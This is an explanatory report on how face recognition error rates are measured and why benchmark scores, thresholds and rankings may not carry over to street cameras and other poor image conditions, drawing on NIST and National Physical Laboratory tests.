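# Testing AI recognition systems for conditions unlike their benchmark data

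## How recognition systems work and how their errors are counted

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to judge whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to identify a face from a shop camera or find wanted people in a crowd. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) dates the first fully automatic system to 1973 and quotes a 1966 paper that attributed the difficulty of the task to "great variability in head rotation and tilt, lighting intensity and angle". In the 2010s, neural networks that learn from millions of photographs replaced hand-designed measurements. By 2018, error rates were two orders of magnitude lower than in 2010, according to *FRVT* (2019), a test report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

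Those low error rates come mostly from clear, posed photographs. Buyers choose systems based on these rates, but many of those systems are then used on faces that are small, blurred, turned away or half covered. Any image classifier can perform worse in use than in tests, but the difference is best documented for face recognition. Its apparent size depends a good deal on which errors the tester counts.

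### From camera to decision

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a NIST slide deck, describes the steps of face recognition in order. Software first detects the face in the frame and aligns it. A neural network then converts the aligned face into a template, which is a list of numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of two different people. A comparison function takes two templates and returns a similarity score, and the system reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy.

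Similarity scores from different algorithms have no common scale. Grother's slides show the scores that four algorithms gave to two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One from 2024 returned 6803.72 and one from 2025 returned 0.4118, both strong matches. A 2014 product returned 2521, which is a failure because nearly half of all comparisons between different people score at least that high on that product. A threshold such as 0.9 or 55 is therefore meaningful only for the product it belongs to.

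A person usually makes the final decision. In live police use, under the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), an operator assesses each alert and an officer on the street decides whether to approach. Reviewers should not treat a low score as evidence that two images show different people, because, as NIST points out, a poor image of the right face also scores low.

### One-to-one comparison, one-to-many search

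Verification compares one face with one stored image, as a phone or a passport gate does. Identification compares a probe (the image of an unknown person) with a gallery of stored images. Police call the gallery a watchlist when the search runs live. Sometimes the operator can assume that the person is in the gallery. In a street crowd, almost nobody is in it, so the system should return no match for most faces.

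Searches also differ in how they use the scores. In the mode Grother calls "lights out", the system returns only candidates above the threshold. In investigation mode, the threshold is zero and the system returns a ranked list of, say, the 50 most similar faces for a person to review, whether or not the right face is in the gallery.

The choice of mode can change the reported accuracy a lot. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested the Cognitec software behind the UK's Police National Database. The test compared 3,513 photographs of volunteers with about 180,000 custody images. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 searches, or 99.91%. With the same software and photographs but a threshold strict enough to remove every false positive in the test, the figure was 91.9%. A vendor who quotes the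 first figure for a system that will run with a threshold is overstating how often it will find the right person.

### The error rates

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 1* (2021), the international standard for these tests, defines the rates for searches. A search is "mated" if the person in the probe has an image in the gallery and "non-mated" if not.

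| Measure | Counted over | Share in which |
|---|---|---|
| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | mated searches | the system returns the right person |
| False negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate | mated searches | the system does not return the right person; equal to 1 − TPIR |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | non-mated searches | the system returns anybody at all |
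| False match rate (FMR) | single comparisons of two different people | the score reaches the threshold |

TPIR depends on the gallery size N, the length of the candidate list R and the threshold T, so it is best written as TPIR(N, R, T). FPIR depends on N and T. It is uninformative for investigative searches because every non-mated search returns candidates, so the rate is always 100%.

FMR and FPIR are easy to confuse, and the difference between them is large. If a search amounts to N separate comparisons, and if those are independent, then

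FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is close to N × FMR while the product is small.

A false match rate of one in a million sounds safe, and for unlocking a phone it may be. In a gallery of a million faces, the same rate would return a stranger in about 63% of non-mated searches. NIST works the sum in the other direction: to hold FPIR to 0.25% in a gallery of 26.1 million images, an algorithm needs a false match rate of about 1 in 10 billion. (NIST adds that some algorithms do not search by N separate comparisons, so the conversion is rough.)

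Testers use the same proportionality to convert results from one watchlist size to another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports an FPIR of 1 in 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800 at a threshold of 55. The testers calculated that rate from a test with a watchlist of 180,000. They counted seven false alerts in about 4,000 passes by volunteers and divided the resulting rate by a hundred. The scaling is reasonable, but the seven alerts came from only three people, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

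Some images never reach the comparison step because the software finds no face or cannot extract a template. In its database test, the National Physical Laboratory treated such a failure as a search that returned nobody. It is fair to count this as a miss on a mated search, but it also counts as a success on a non-mated search, so a system that failed on every blurred face would have a perfect FPIR on those faces. A tester who excluded the failures would report a higher TPIR for the same software. How failures are counted hardly matters with posed photographs (there was one failure in the 3,513 mated searches), but it could matter a great deal with bad images.

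### Moving the threshold

Imagine two heaps of scores along one line. One holds the scores of the right person in mated searches, mostly high. The other holds the best score that any stranger reached in each non-mated search, mostly lower. The heaps overlap. The threshold is a cut across both: mated scores below it are misses, and strangers' scores above it are false positives. The National Physical Laboratory published the result of making the cut at five places for the Cognitec software:

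| Threshold | TPIR | Misses | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 is a good trade, since it recovers 5.5% of the mated searches and raises the false positive rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 recovers another 0.3% but raises the false positive rate by 19.5 points. The right threshold depends on how the system is used. A detective with a single photograph and an afternoon to check the results might accept the bottom row, but its false positive rate would be too high for a camera over a busy pavement.

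The pavement case needs some arithmetic, because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. The London deployments that supplied video for the live test had crowds of 24,000 to 38,000 a day. Two systems might each scan 30,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. The first has the 89% TPIR that the National Physical Laboratory measured at threshold 55, and an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, the ceiling that police guidance suggests. The second keeps the much lower FPIR of 1 in 57,000 but recognises only half of the people on the watchlist, as might happen with worse images.

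| | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Wanted people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPIR 89%, FPIR 1 in 1,000 | about 9 | about 30 | 23% | about 1 |
| TPIR 50%, FPIR 1 in 57,000 | about 5 | about 0.5 | 90% | about 5 |

A police force running the second system could truthfully say that nine in ten of its alerts were right, even though the system missed half the people the police were looking for. Its log of alerts would not include the people it missed. The share of right alerts also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd. If only one walks by instead of ten, the first system's share drops from 23% to 3%, with no change in the software.

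Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all passers-by whom the system handles correctly, is misleading. The first system scores 99.90% and the second 99.98%, but a camera that is switched off scores 99.97%, because it is wrong about only ten people.

### What a poor image does

ISO/IEC separates variation that comes from the sensor and the transmission from variation that comes from how people present themselves. A better camera or better lighting can fix the first kind. Fixing the second requires someone to notice the problem and take another picture, which is possible at a passport office but not with a street camera.

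The usual measure of resolution is inter-eye distance, the number of pixels between the eyes. The volunteers' photographs in the Cognitec test had about 200. *Biometric acceptability*, a page from the Philippine government training agency TESDA, recommends at least 32 pixels for reliable template extraction with MegaMatcher, a commercial face engine, and 64 or more for better results. These must be native pixels, since enlarging a small face adds no detail. CCTV designers instead count pixels across the whole face. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025*, a guide from the camera maker Axis, lists 80 pixels across a face 16 cm wide for the "validate" grade and 40 for "characterize". Adult eyes are roughly 6.3 cm apart, so these grades give about 32 and 16 pixels between the eyes. The first barely meets the minimum recommended for MegaMatcher, and the second is about half that minimum.

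A face image can have enough pixels and still be unusable. Someone who crosses the frame at walking pace, 1.4 metres a second, moves 2.8 cm during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. At the "validate" grade, this movement blurs every edge over 14 pixels, nearly half the distance between the eyes. Turning the head hides one side of the face and shortens the distance between the eyes in the image, by half at 60 degrees. A mask, sunglasses, a hat or another pedestrian can cover part of the face, leaving the network less of it to analyse. Hard shadow and glare obliterate patches of facial features, and video compression discards fine texture that the lens captured.

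Grother calls the range of conditions in which recognition should work the "capture envelope", and gives its pose limits as about 5 degrees of turn or nod and 8 degrees of tilt. The best current algorithms can work far outside those limits. In the same slides, a search with a photograph of Grother in full profile returns a frontal portrait from 2004 as the top match in a gallery of 12 million other people. Searches with other pictures of Grother fail, and photographs of one person provide little evidence about error rates.

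Poor images usually lower mated scores, bringing them closer to the scores for different people. The right face may still rank first, so investigative searches, which use no threshold, are affected less. NIST reported that one 2018 Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.3% of mugshot searches and 3.3% of searches with press and amateur photographs. With a threshold that held FPIR to 1 in 100, it missed the right person in 1.2% of the mugshot searches and 34.4% of the others. The two sets of searches also used different galleries, so image quality may not account for all of the increase.

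Bad images can cause false alerts as well as misses. Grother shows that a face image of 32 by 24 pixels can score high against an image of a different person, and that false matches and false non-matches both rise as the head turns. A threshold chosen on good photographs therefore does not guarantee either error rate on bad ones. The National Physical Laboratory warns that users may have to retune the threshold to the quality of their own probe images.

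### Three kinds of test

ISO/IEC sorts performance tests by how close they come to real use. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on a stored collection of images. It is easy to repeat, can produce a very large number of comparisons, and uses the same images for every algorithm. A scenario evaluation tests the whole system, including the camera, with recruited people in a staged version of the application. An operational evaluation measures a system in its actual setting, with the people who use it or walk past it.

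Testing in live use is more realistic, but ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 6* (2012) explains that nobody there generally knows the ground truth, meaning who each person really is. The operator can count how often the system reported a match, but cannot calculate a miss rate without extra observation. For a live watchlist, the College of Policing accepts only one way to measure the true-positive identification rate (TPIR): send known people through the crowd, with their photographs on the watchlist, and count how many of their passes raise an alert. Operational tests also count people who stand badly or ignore instructions, whom laboratory calculations often leave out.

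Evaluation labels can be misleading on their own. The National Physical Laboratory classes its live-recognition study as a technology evaluation because the algorithm processed recorded video. But the video came from five real police deployments, where 401 volunteers walked among the public on the street in bright summer weather. The volunteers were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.

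## Why a benchmark score may not carry over: the theory

Tests on stored images and tests in a street both produce averages. A miss rate of 1% means 1% of the images that the tester happened to use. Suppose the tester sorts those images by condition, such as sharp, blurred or masked. Let e(c) be the system's error rate in condition c, and P(c) the share of benchmark images in that condition. The benchmark error is then

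Σ P(c) × e(c).

In use, condition c has a different share, Q(c), and the expected error is Σ Q(c) × e(c). This average can change a lot even if the software and its error rate in each condition stay the same. For example, a hypothetical system might miss 1% of listed people in sharp images and 40% in blurred ones. It would miss 1.8% on a benchmark with 98% sharp images, but 28% with a street camera that delivers only 30% sharp images.

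The general version replaces conditions with single images. If x is an image, y the correct answer, and ℓ a loss that equals 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the expected error of a system f is E[ℓ(f(x), y)], averaged over the distribution P that the test images come from. Distribution shift means that the images in use come from a different distribution, Q. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs, from concept shift, a change in the right answer for a given input. The invented system suffers only covariate shift, but concept shift also occurs with faces. An image of a face 16 pixels wide might fit only one person in a benchmark of 200 employees, but the same image could fit many people in a city.

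### Images, crowds and galleries

Moving from a benchmark to a street usually changes the images, the proportion of listed people and the size of the gallery all at once. These changes affect different error rates:

| Change | TPIR | FPIR | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer probe images, same threshold | usually falls | can rise or fall | can rise or fall |
| Fewer listed people in the crowd | same | same | falls |
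| Larger gallery, same threshold | about the same | rises | falls |
| Larger gallery, threshold raised to hold FPIR | falls | same | falls |

The effect of the crowd follows from Bayes' rule. If a fraction π of passers-by are on the watchlist, the share of alerts that are right is

π × TPIR / (π × TPIR + (1 − π) × FPIR).

The street system had a TPIR of 89% and an FPIR of 1 in 1,000, and only 23% of its alerts were right. With the same rates, 99.9% of its alerts would be right in a test where half of the searches were mated. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) introduced a benchmark that enrolled only 3,000 of the 5,319 test subjects who had several images, so that some searches would be non-mated. TPIR and FPIR do not depend on π, so it makes sense to report them separately. However, they stay the same only if the listed people in the crowd look like the ones in the test, and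 someone who knows the police are looking for them may well hide their face under a cap.

### Reweighting the test data

A tester who knows the mix of images in use can correct a benchmark average without running a new test. The tester multiplies the error on each benchmark image by Q(c)/P(c), which is condition c's share of the images in use divided by its share of the benchmark, and then averages the results. In the invented example, each sharp image counts 0.31 times and each blurred image 35 times, and the weighted miss rate is 28%, the same as the miss rate in use.

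That answer depends almost entirely on the few blurred images. If the benchmark has 1,000 images, 20 of them blurred, and the system misses 8 of those 20, the result is compatible with a true miss rate on blurred images anywhere from about 19% to 64%, which puts the field estimate between 14% and 45%. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,000 weighted images carry about as much information as 41 unweighted ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports this problem with image classifiers. In all but one of the study's datasets, the minority groups had only two samples. Validation scores substantially overestimated test performance and sometimes led the researchers to choose the wrong settings.

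If the benchmark has no blurred images, P(c) is zero and the weight is undefined. The tester knows that sharp images contribute 0.3 percentage points of misses but has no miss rate for the other 70% of the traffic, so the field miss rate could be anything from 0.3% to 70.3%. To narrow that range, the tester needs either new blurred images or an assumption about how blur affects the system.

*Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) points out that NIST has added webcam images from US service desks to its mugshots, and that the webcam images make up 14% of the dataset. Counting them more heavily would give a better estimate of face recognition accuracy at a service desk, but not on a rainy street. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues more generally that a benchmark average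 cannot be defended as a guarantee unless someone can justify the assumptions that connect the test data to the use.

### Moving a threshold to new images

A threshold is also an estimate from test data. The tester compares images of many pairs of different people, finds the score that only, for example, one pair in a million reaches, and sets the threshold there. On other images, a different share of pairs will reach that score.

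Small changes in scores matter because the threshold sits far out in the tail of the distribution. Suppose strangers' scores follow a normal curve, and the tester sets the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above their mean, which gives a false match rate of one in a million. If poorer images raise those scores by half a standard deviation, the false match rate rises to about eleven in a million. Suppose same-person scores also follow a normal curve, with a mean three standard deviations above the threshold, so the system misses 0.13% of them. If poorer images lower those scores by two standard deviations, it misses 16%.

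Blur lowers mated scores because it removes detail that two images of the same person would otherwise share. Its effect on strangers' scores is less predictable. Kim and colleagues suggest that these scores could rise because, when facial details are missing, models have to rely on cues that many people share, such as beards and hair colour.

The EU's new border system sets error targets for its central matching service but does not specify how member states should choose thresholds for their own checks. In *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*, Apila (2026) measured how well thresholds transfer in passport-style checks. Apila took a small face recognition network that scores 99.80% on a standard benchmark of web photographs, set thresholds on two collections of computer-generated faces, and applied them to real photographs. For a target false match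 rate of 0.1%, one collection gave a threshold of 0.492 and the other 0.640. On Color FERET, a set of controlled frontal portraits, these thresholds gave false match rates of 0.0007% and 0.0002%, more than a hundred times lower than the target.

An overly strict threshold rejects more same-person pairs than necessary. At the strictest target, 0.001%, the threshold from one collection rejected 0.2% of these pairs and the threshold from the other rejected 5.9%. The thresholds were too strict because the network gave pairs of synthetic strangers higher similarity scores (averaging 0.107 and 0.199) than pairs of real strangers (0.015). Conversely, a threshold set on the real portraits would accept too many impostors if it were used on images where strangers score higher.

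Apila's average score for mated (same-person) pairs also fell, from 0.876 in the controlled portraits to 0.692 in a set of unconstrained photographs. Pairs of strangers averaged 0.015 in both. A same-person pair scoring 0.692 would fail the strictest threshold, 0.725.

How well a threshold transfers can also depend on the direction. *Doctor Trigger* (2026) reports a test on three datasets from research on manipulated faces. A threshold fitted on FF++ to reject 1% of unmanipulated faces rejected 9.7% of those in DFDC, while one fitted on DFDC rejected none in FF++. Across all the pairings, rejection rates ranged from zero to about 125 times the target. Enrolment also differed for DFDC, so differences in the images may not be the only cause.

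Even on the right kind of images, a low false match rate is hard to measure reliably. *A Framework for Improving the Performance of Verification Algorithms* (2014) argued that setting the threshold for a low rate from data is inherently ill-conditioned, because only a small part of the data is relevant. Color FERET gave Apila 3.7 million pairs of images of different people, so a false match rate of 0.0002% corresponds to about seven pairs. The pairs all come from 994 people, and many share an image. *On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) notes that scores from such pairs are not independent, so one unusual portrait could account for all seven false matches.

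### Larger galleries

The formula for converting a false match rate (FMR) into FPIR is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. One comparison with a stranger stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR, so N independent comparisons all stay below it with probability (1 − FMR)^N. Otherwise, the search returns somebody. At a false match rate of one in a million, FPIR is about 0.18% for a watchlist of 1,800 and about 16% for a gallery of 180,000.

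The N comparisons are not independent because they all use the same probe, and some faces (and some bad images) resemble many others. Suppose one person in 100 has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and everybody else has a rate of zero. The average is still one in a million. With a gallery of 180,000, that one person causes a false alert almost every time, so FPIR is 1% instead of the 16% the formula gives. With a gallery of 1,800, FPIR is 0.16%, close to the formula's result.

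So the formula can overstate the false alerts from a large gallery, and scaling down from a large gallery can understate those from a small one. A tester who measured a false alert rate of 1% with the gallery of 180,000 and divided by a hundred would predict 0.01% for the watchlist of 1,800, which is about sixteen times too low. The National Physical Laboratory scaled its Corsight result down in this way. The error there is probably small, because the three people behind the seven false alerts set off an alert on only a quarter of their passes, if they walked past about as often as the average volunteer.

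The same arithmetic applies to crowd size. If each of n people has a probability q of causing a false alert, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) puts the critical crowd size at the point where n × q reaches about 1. If q is 1 in 57,000, as the laboratory estimates, a day with 30,000 passers-by has a 41% chance of at least one false alert.

In searches without a threshold, a larger gallery pushes the right person down the list. Let p be the probability that a random stranger outscores the right person for a given probe. In a gallery of N people, the right person comes first only if none of the N − 1 strangers scores higher, which has probability (1 − p)^(N−1) if the scores are independent. For a clear probe, p might be one in a million, and the right person still comes first 99% of the time in a gallery of 10,000. For a blurred probe, p might be one in a thousand,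 and the right person comes first 82% of the time in a gallery of 200 but almost never in a gallery of 10,000. A test with a small gallery can therefore miss most of the accuracy that poor images would lose in a large one.

Kim and colleagues tested this on IJB-S, a benchmark that searches surveillance video of 202 people against good-quality stills. They added strangers from another dataset to the gallery:

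| Gallery size | Right person first | TPIR at an FPIR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | 62.0% | 46.1% |
| 1,202 | 56.1% | 43.7% |
| 5,202 | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| 10,202 | 48.4% | 38.0% |

First-place accuracy falls by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in gallery size. The strangers' photographs came from a different source, which may have made them easier to tell apart from the 202 subjects, so a real gallery of 10,000 could be harder. Gallery size matters much less with good images. Kim and colleagues cite a miss rate of 0.13% for the best algorithm in a NIST test that searched border photographs against 12.4 million people.

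*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews other studies that found a similar pattern. In one, first-place accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of gallery size, from 1,000 to 64,000 people. According to another, this happens because strangers' scores shift upwards as the gallery grows, while mated scores hardly change.

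A straight line cannot hold indefinitely, since it would eventually drop below zero. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, propose a curve with two parameters. Their model begins with records that match exactly. If four people share the same recorded details, a guess picks the right one a quarter of the time, so the expected share of correct identifications in a population of n is

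κ(n) = (1/n) Σ 1/|S(x)|,

where S(x) is the set of people who share the details of person x. One parameter, entropy, measures how much identifying information the details carry on average. The other, tail complexity, controls how gradually accuracy declines. A researcher fits both to results from small galleries and extends the curve. A method that identifies 99% of people in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000 would, on this model, identify only 21% in a gallery of 10,000.

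The derivation does not strictly cover faces, because two photographs of one person never match exactly. The forecasts are also less accurate for machine-learning methods, which include face recognition. For populations ten times larger than the test, the typical error was 10.2 percentage points for these methods, compared with 5.1 for exact matching. It rose to 18.3 points for a hundredfold increase and 23.4 for a thousandfold increase. Rocher and colleagues also forecast that Google's FaceNet, tested on a million faces, would correctly identify 62% of all 7.53 billion people from a single photograph. That population is more than 7,000 times larger than the test, so the 62% is very uncertain. The forecast also assumes photographs like those in the test and a gallery that contains everyone, so it is a poor guide to how a street camera would perform.

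### Does the best system stay the best?

There is evidence that a benchmark can help a buyer choose the right product even if scores drop in use. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many image classifiers on ordinary test data and on shifted data, including satellite and wildlife photographs. When they plotted each model's accuracy on one against its accuracy on the other, the points lay close to a line. The pattern was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes from such evidence that scores on ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, do not transfer to other image sets, but that model rankings largely do, which is enough for tracking engineering progress. A police force needs more than a ranking, because the best available product may still miss too many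 people.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question the ranking as well. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, they argue that the line can be an artefact of averaging. They searched shifted test sets for groups of images on which models with higher benchmark accuracy did worse, and found some that covered more than half of the test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a university article on the study, reports that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, even though their average performance there was high. The researchers deliberately looked for groups that broke the pattern, so the result does not mean that a typical new site would reverse the ranking.

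*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers an explanation for why the line appears so often. Models can learn shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass behind it, and this shortcut does harm only when the link between cow and grass breaks. Most popular benchmarks for shifted data leave such links intact, so models that exploit them score well. The paper recommends testing on data from natural upheavals, such as a pandemic. The masks of 2020 were such an upheaval for face recognition.

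Rankings can also depend on which new dataset the tester chooses. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, trained 11 networks on images from a swallowed capsule camera and tested them on two outside datasets. The original ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking on the first dataset and 0.19 with the ranking on the second, where 1 would mean the same order. The network that ranked first on the second dataset had originally ranked seventh. Part of the disagreement is probably noise, because the study compared only 11 networks, and even the rankings on two halves of the original dataset had a correlation of only 0.57.

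Tables compiled by Kim and colleagues allow a similar check for faces. They list 13 models with scores on both CFP-FP, a benchmark of good-quality frontal and profile photographs, and IJB-S, a surveillance benchmark. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.43. The model ranked first on CFP-FP is fifth on IJB-S, and the one ranked tenth is third. All 13 score between 98.4% and 99.2% on CFP-FP, so tiny differences decide the order, but their IJB-S scores range from 60% to 73%. A buyer who chose by CFP-FP score would avoid the weakest models but could easily miss the ones that handle surveillance video best.

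### Estimating accuracy without labels

Field images are plentiful but rarely labelled, so several methods try to estimate accuracy without labels. One of the simplest, average thresholded confidence, uses the confidence that a classifier assigns to each output. The tester uses labelled benchmark images to set a confidence cut-off, and the share of field images above it is the predicted accuracy. Another method runs several models on the same field images and infers their accuracy from how often they agree.

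Yu and colleagues tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They called a method effective on a dataset if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with their true ranking. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures with artificial blur, noise and similar damage. None was effective on iWildCam or TerraInc, two wildlife datasets in which the shift comes from new camera locations, although five were effective on another dataset with unusual camera angles. All ten also failed on a celebrity dataset where the task was to spot blond hair and the hard cases were blond men. They probably failed because the models had learned to associate blond hair with women and were confidently wrong about the men.

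Success on artificial blur is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a new street camera. A method can also rank models correctly and still give the wrong error rate for every one of them. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) reports that several methods became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others. A street crowd has this imbalance, since very few of the people in it are on the list.

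## How NIST tests face recognition algorithms

Buyers who cannot label their own field images usually rely on someone else's labelled test. For face recognition, this is nearly always NIST's Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), known until 2023 as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). It has separate tracks for one-to-one verification and one-to-many identification. Canmetin and colleagues call the benchmark central to legitimising face recognition worldwide, including its use by London's Metropolitan Police.

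### Sealed software, unseen images

A developer wraps its software in a C++ interface that NIST specifies, runs a validation package, encrypts the result and submits it to NIST. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide. NIST allows each developer one submission every four months, according to the programme's home page, *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). NIST receives only compiled code and treats it as a black box. It runs the code on its own images and publishes the error rates under the developer's name.

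*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) explains most of the choices behind NIST's tests. Developers never see the test images, so they cannot train on them. This also matches ordinary practice, since vendors often install software without access to the customer's images. NIST does not train or tune the algorithms, because installed software usually stays fixed until the next upgrade. It runs every algorithm on the same images, so differences in the results come from the software. To keep the comparison fair, NIST also counts refusals to process an image along with recognition errors.

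The test is very large because low error rates are hard to measure with few searches. The mugshot test has about 331,000 non-mated searches, so an FPIR of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to about 331 false positives. The National Physical Laboratory's estimate for Corsight was based on only seven false positives. With a gallery of 12 million people, the non-mated searches involve almost 4 trillion comparisons.

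When miss rates are very low, errors in the test data can account for much of them. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC failed to rank the right person first in 0.31% of mugshot searches. After NIST removed profile views, pictures of objects and mislabelled identities, the figure fell to 0.13%, which means bad records had caused more than half of the misses. The corrected figure is a better measure of the algorithm, but real police databases also contain bad records, and NIST advises users to add an allowance for them to every miss rate it publishes.

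The software NIST tests may also differ from the software on sale. NIST's participation terms do not require a submission to be commercially available or in use anywhere. Versions from the same company can differ greatly in accuracy. NEC's June 2018 entry missed 3.20% of mugshot searches, while its October entry missed 0.31% on the same measure. A buyer therefore needs to know which version the vendor will install.

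### The image sets

By 2021, NIST was using six kinds of image in the identification track:

| Set | How the picture is taken | Typical size in pixels | Main defects | Distance from street video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | Attended interview, with dedicated camera and lighting | 300 × 300 | Few | Very far; serves as the gallery |
| Mugshot | Routine US police photography, 2002 to 2017 | 480 × 600 | Slight head turns | Very far |
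| Profile | Same session as the mugshot, from the side | not stated | 90-degree view | Extreme pose, but studio conditions |
| Webcam | Cheap webcam on a movable mount, in detention | 240 × 240 | Poor angle, low contrast, heavy compression | Some similar defects, but close range |
| Border | Inexpensive camera in an immigration lane | 320 × 240 | Turned heads, bright backgrounds, bystanders | Nearer, but one traveller at a time |
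| Kiosk | Camera above a touch screen, with no instruction to look up | 320 × 240 | Heads bowed, faces cut off, underexposure | Nearest in behaviour |

Even the poor-quality sets show people close to the camera. In a passport-style portrait, the eyes are about a quarter of the image width apart, so a webcam picture framed that way has about 60 pixels between them, compared with about 32 in a CCTV image at the "validate" grade. None of the six sets has motion blur from people walking past, or faces partly hidden by other pedestrians.

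The kiosk pictures are the best guide to performance on a street because the travellers were not posing. They were looking at a screen, sometimes with heads bowed more than 45 degrees, much like pedestrians looking at their phones. Miss rates on these pictures often exceeded 20% in 2021, even with the more accurate algorithms. The volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's street test were told not to look down at their phones, so that test largely avoided this problem.

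NIST gives the software a label with each image, such as "mugshot" or "wild", which an algorithm could use to adapt its processing. The operator of a real installation could also tell the software what kind of camera it uses, so the label is probably a small advantage.

The 2019 tests included a harder set of 2.5 million press and amateur photographs from the internet, which is missing from the 2021 list. The list may have changed again since, because NIST closed its tests until September 8, 2025 to upgrade its computers and add new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025).

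### Identification and investigation

NIST scores the same software with and without a similarity threshold. For investigation, it sets no threshold and counts a miss when the right person is not first on the candidate list or, under a looser criterion, not in the first 50. For identification, the "lights out" mode, it fixes the false positive identification rate (FPIR) and counts the searches in which the right person is in the database but scores below the resulting threshold.

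Even with mugshots, miss rates are much higher when NIST limits false positives. In 2021, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in roughly 0.1% of searches of the 12-million-person gallery. When NIST allowed false positives in only 1 in 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the gallery, the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of the people who were, and the other leading algorithms missed more than 8%.

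Grother and colleagues attribute the steep rise to an overlap between the lowest mated scores and the highest non-mated scores. Poor or old photographs give some mated searches low scores, while lookalikes and twins give some non-mated searches very high ones. Identical twins very often score above even strict thresholds. NIST estimates that hundreds of thousands of people in the mugshot collection are twins, so some false positives will remain however strict the threshold.

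NIST runs searches for people who are not in the database (non-mated searches) with each kind of image, so it can set the match threshold on images like those it is testing. Its miss rates therefore don't include the errors caused by using a threshold set on portraits with a street camera.

### Results in 2026

In August 2026, the vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in all the mugshot identification tests, including the one with 12 million people, and in the test that searches border photographs against visa portraits. It made over 40% fewer errors in the visa-border test than its 2025 submission did. It may not keep its lead, since *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American newcomer, had risen quickly up the identification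 rankings.

*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reports that the differences between the top algorithms are shrinking. Vendors now also compete on profile views and on scaling to large galleries. The leaders' miss rates were already very low in 2024, when ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* gave NEC's as 0.15%. With rates this low, the choice between the top few products matters much less than whether the buyer's images resemble the test images.

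### How the order changes with the images

The 2019 report allows a direct comparison, because it lists miss rates for the same eight algorithms on three kinds of image. FPIR is 1% throughout:

| Algorithm | Mugshots | Webcam | Press and amateur photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-3 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| Yitu-4 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 30.6% |
| Microsoft-5 | 1.2% | 4.1% | 34.4% |
| Everai-3 | 1.8% | 6.0% | 35.7% |
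| NtechLab-6 | 2.1% | 5.9% | 38.1% |
| VisionLabs-5 | 2.2% | 8.7% | 34.4% |
| Cognitec-3 | 2.8% | 10.0% | 32.5% |
| Idemia-5 | 2.8% | 10.2% | 34.0% |

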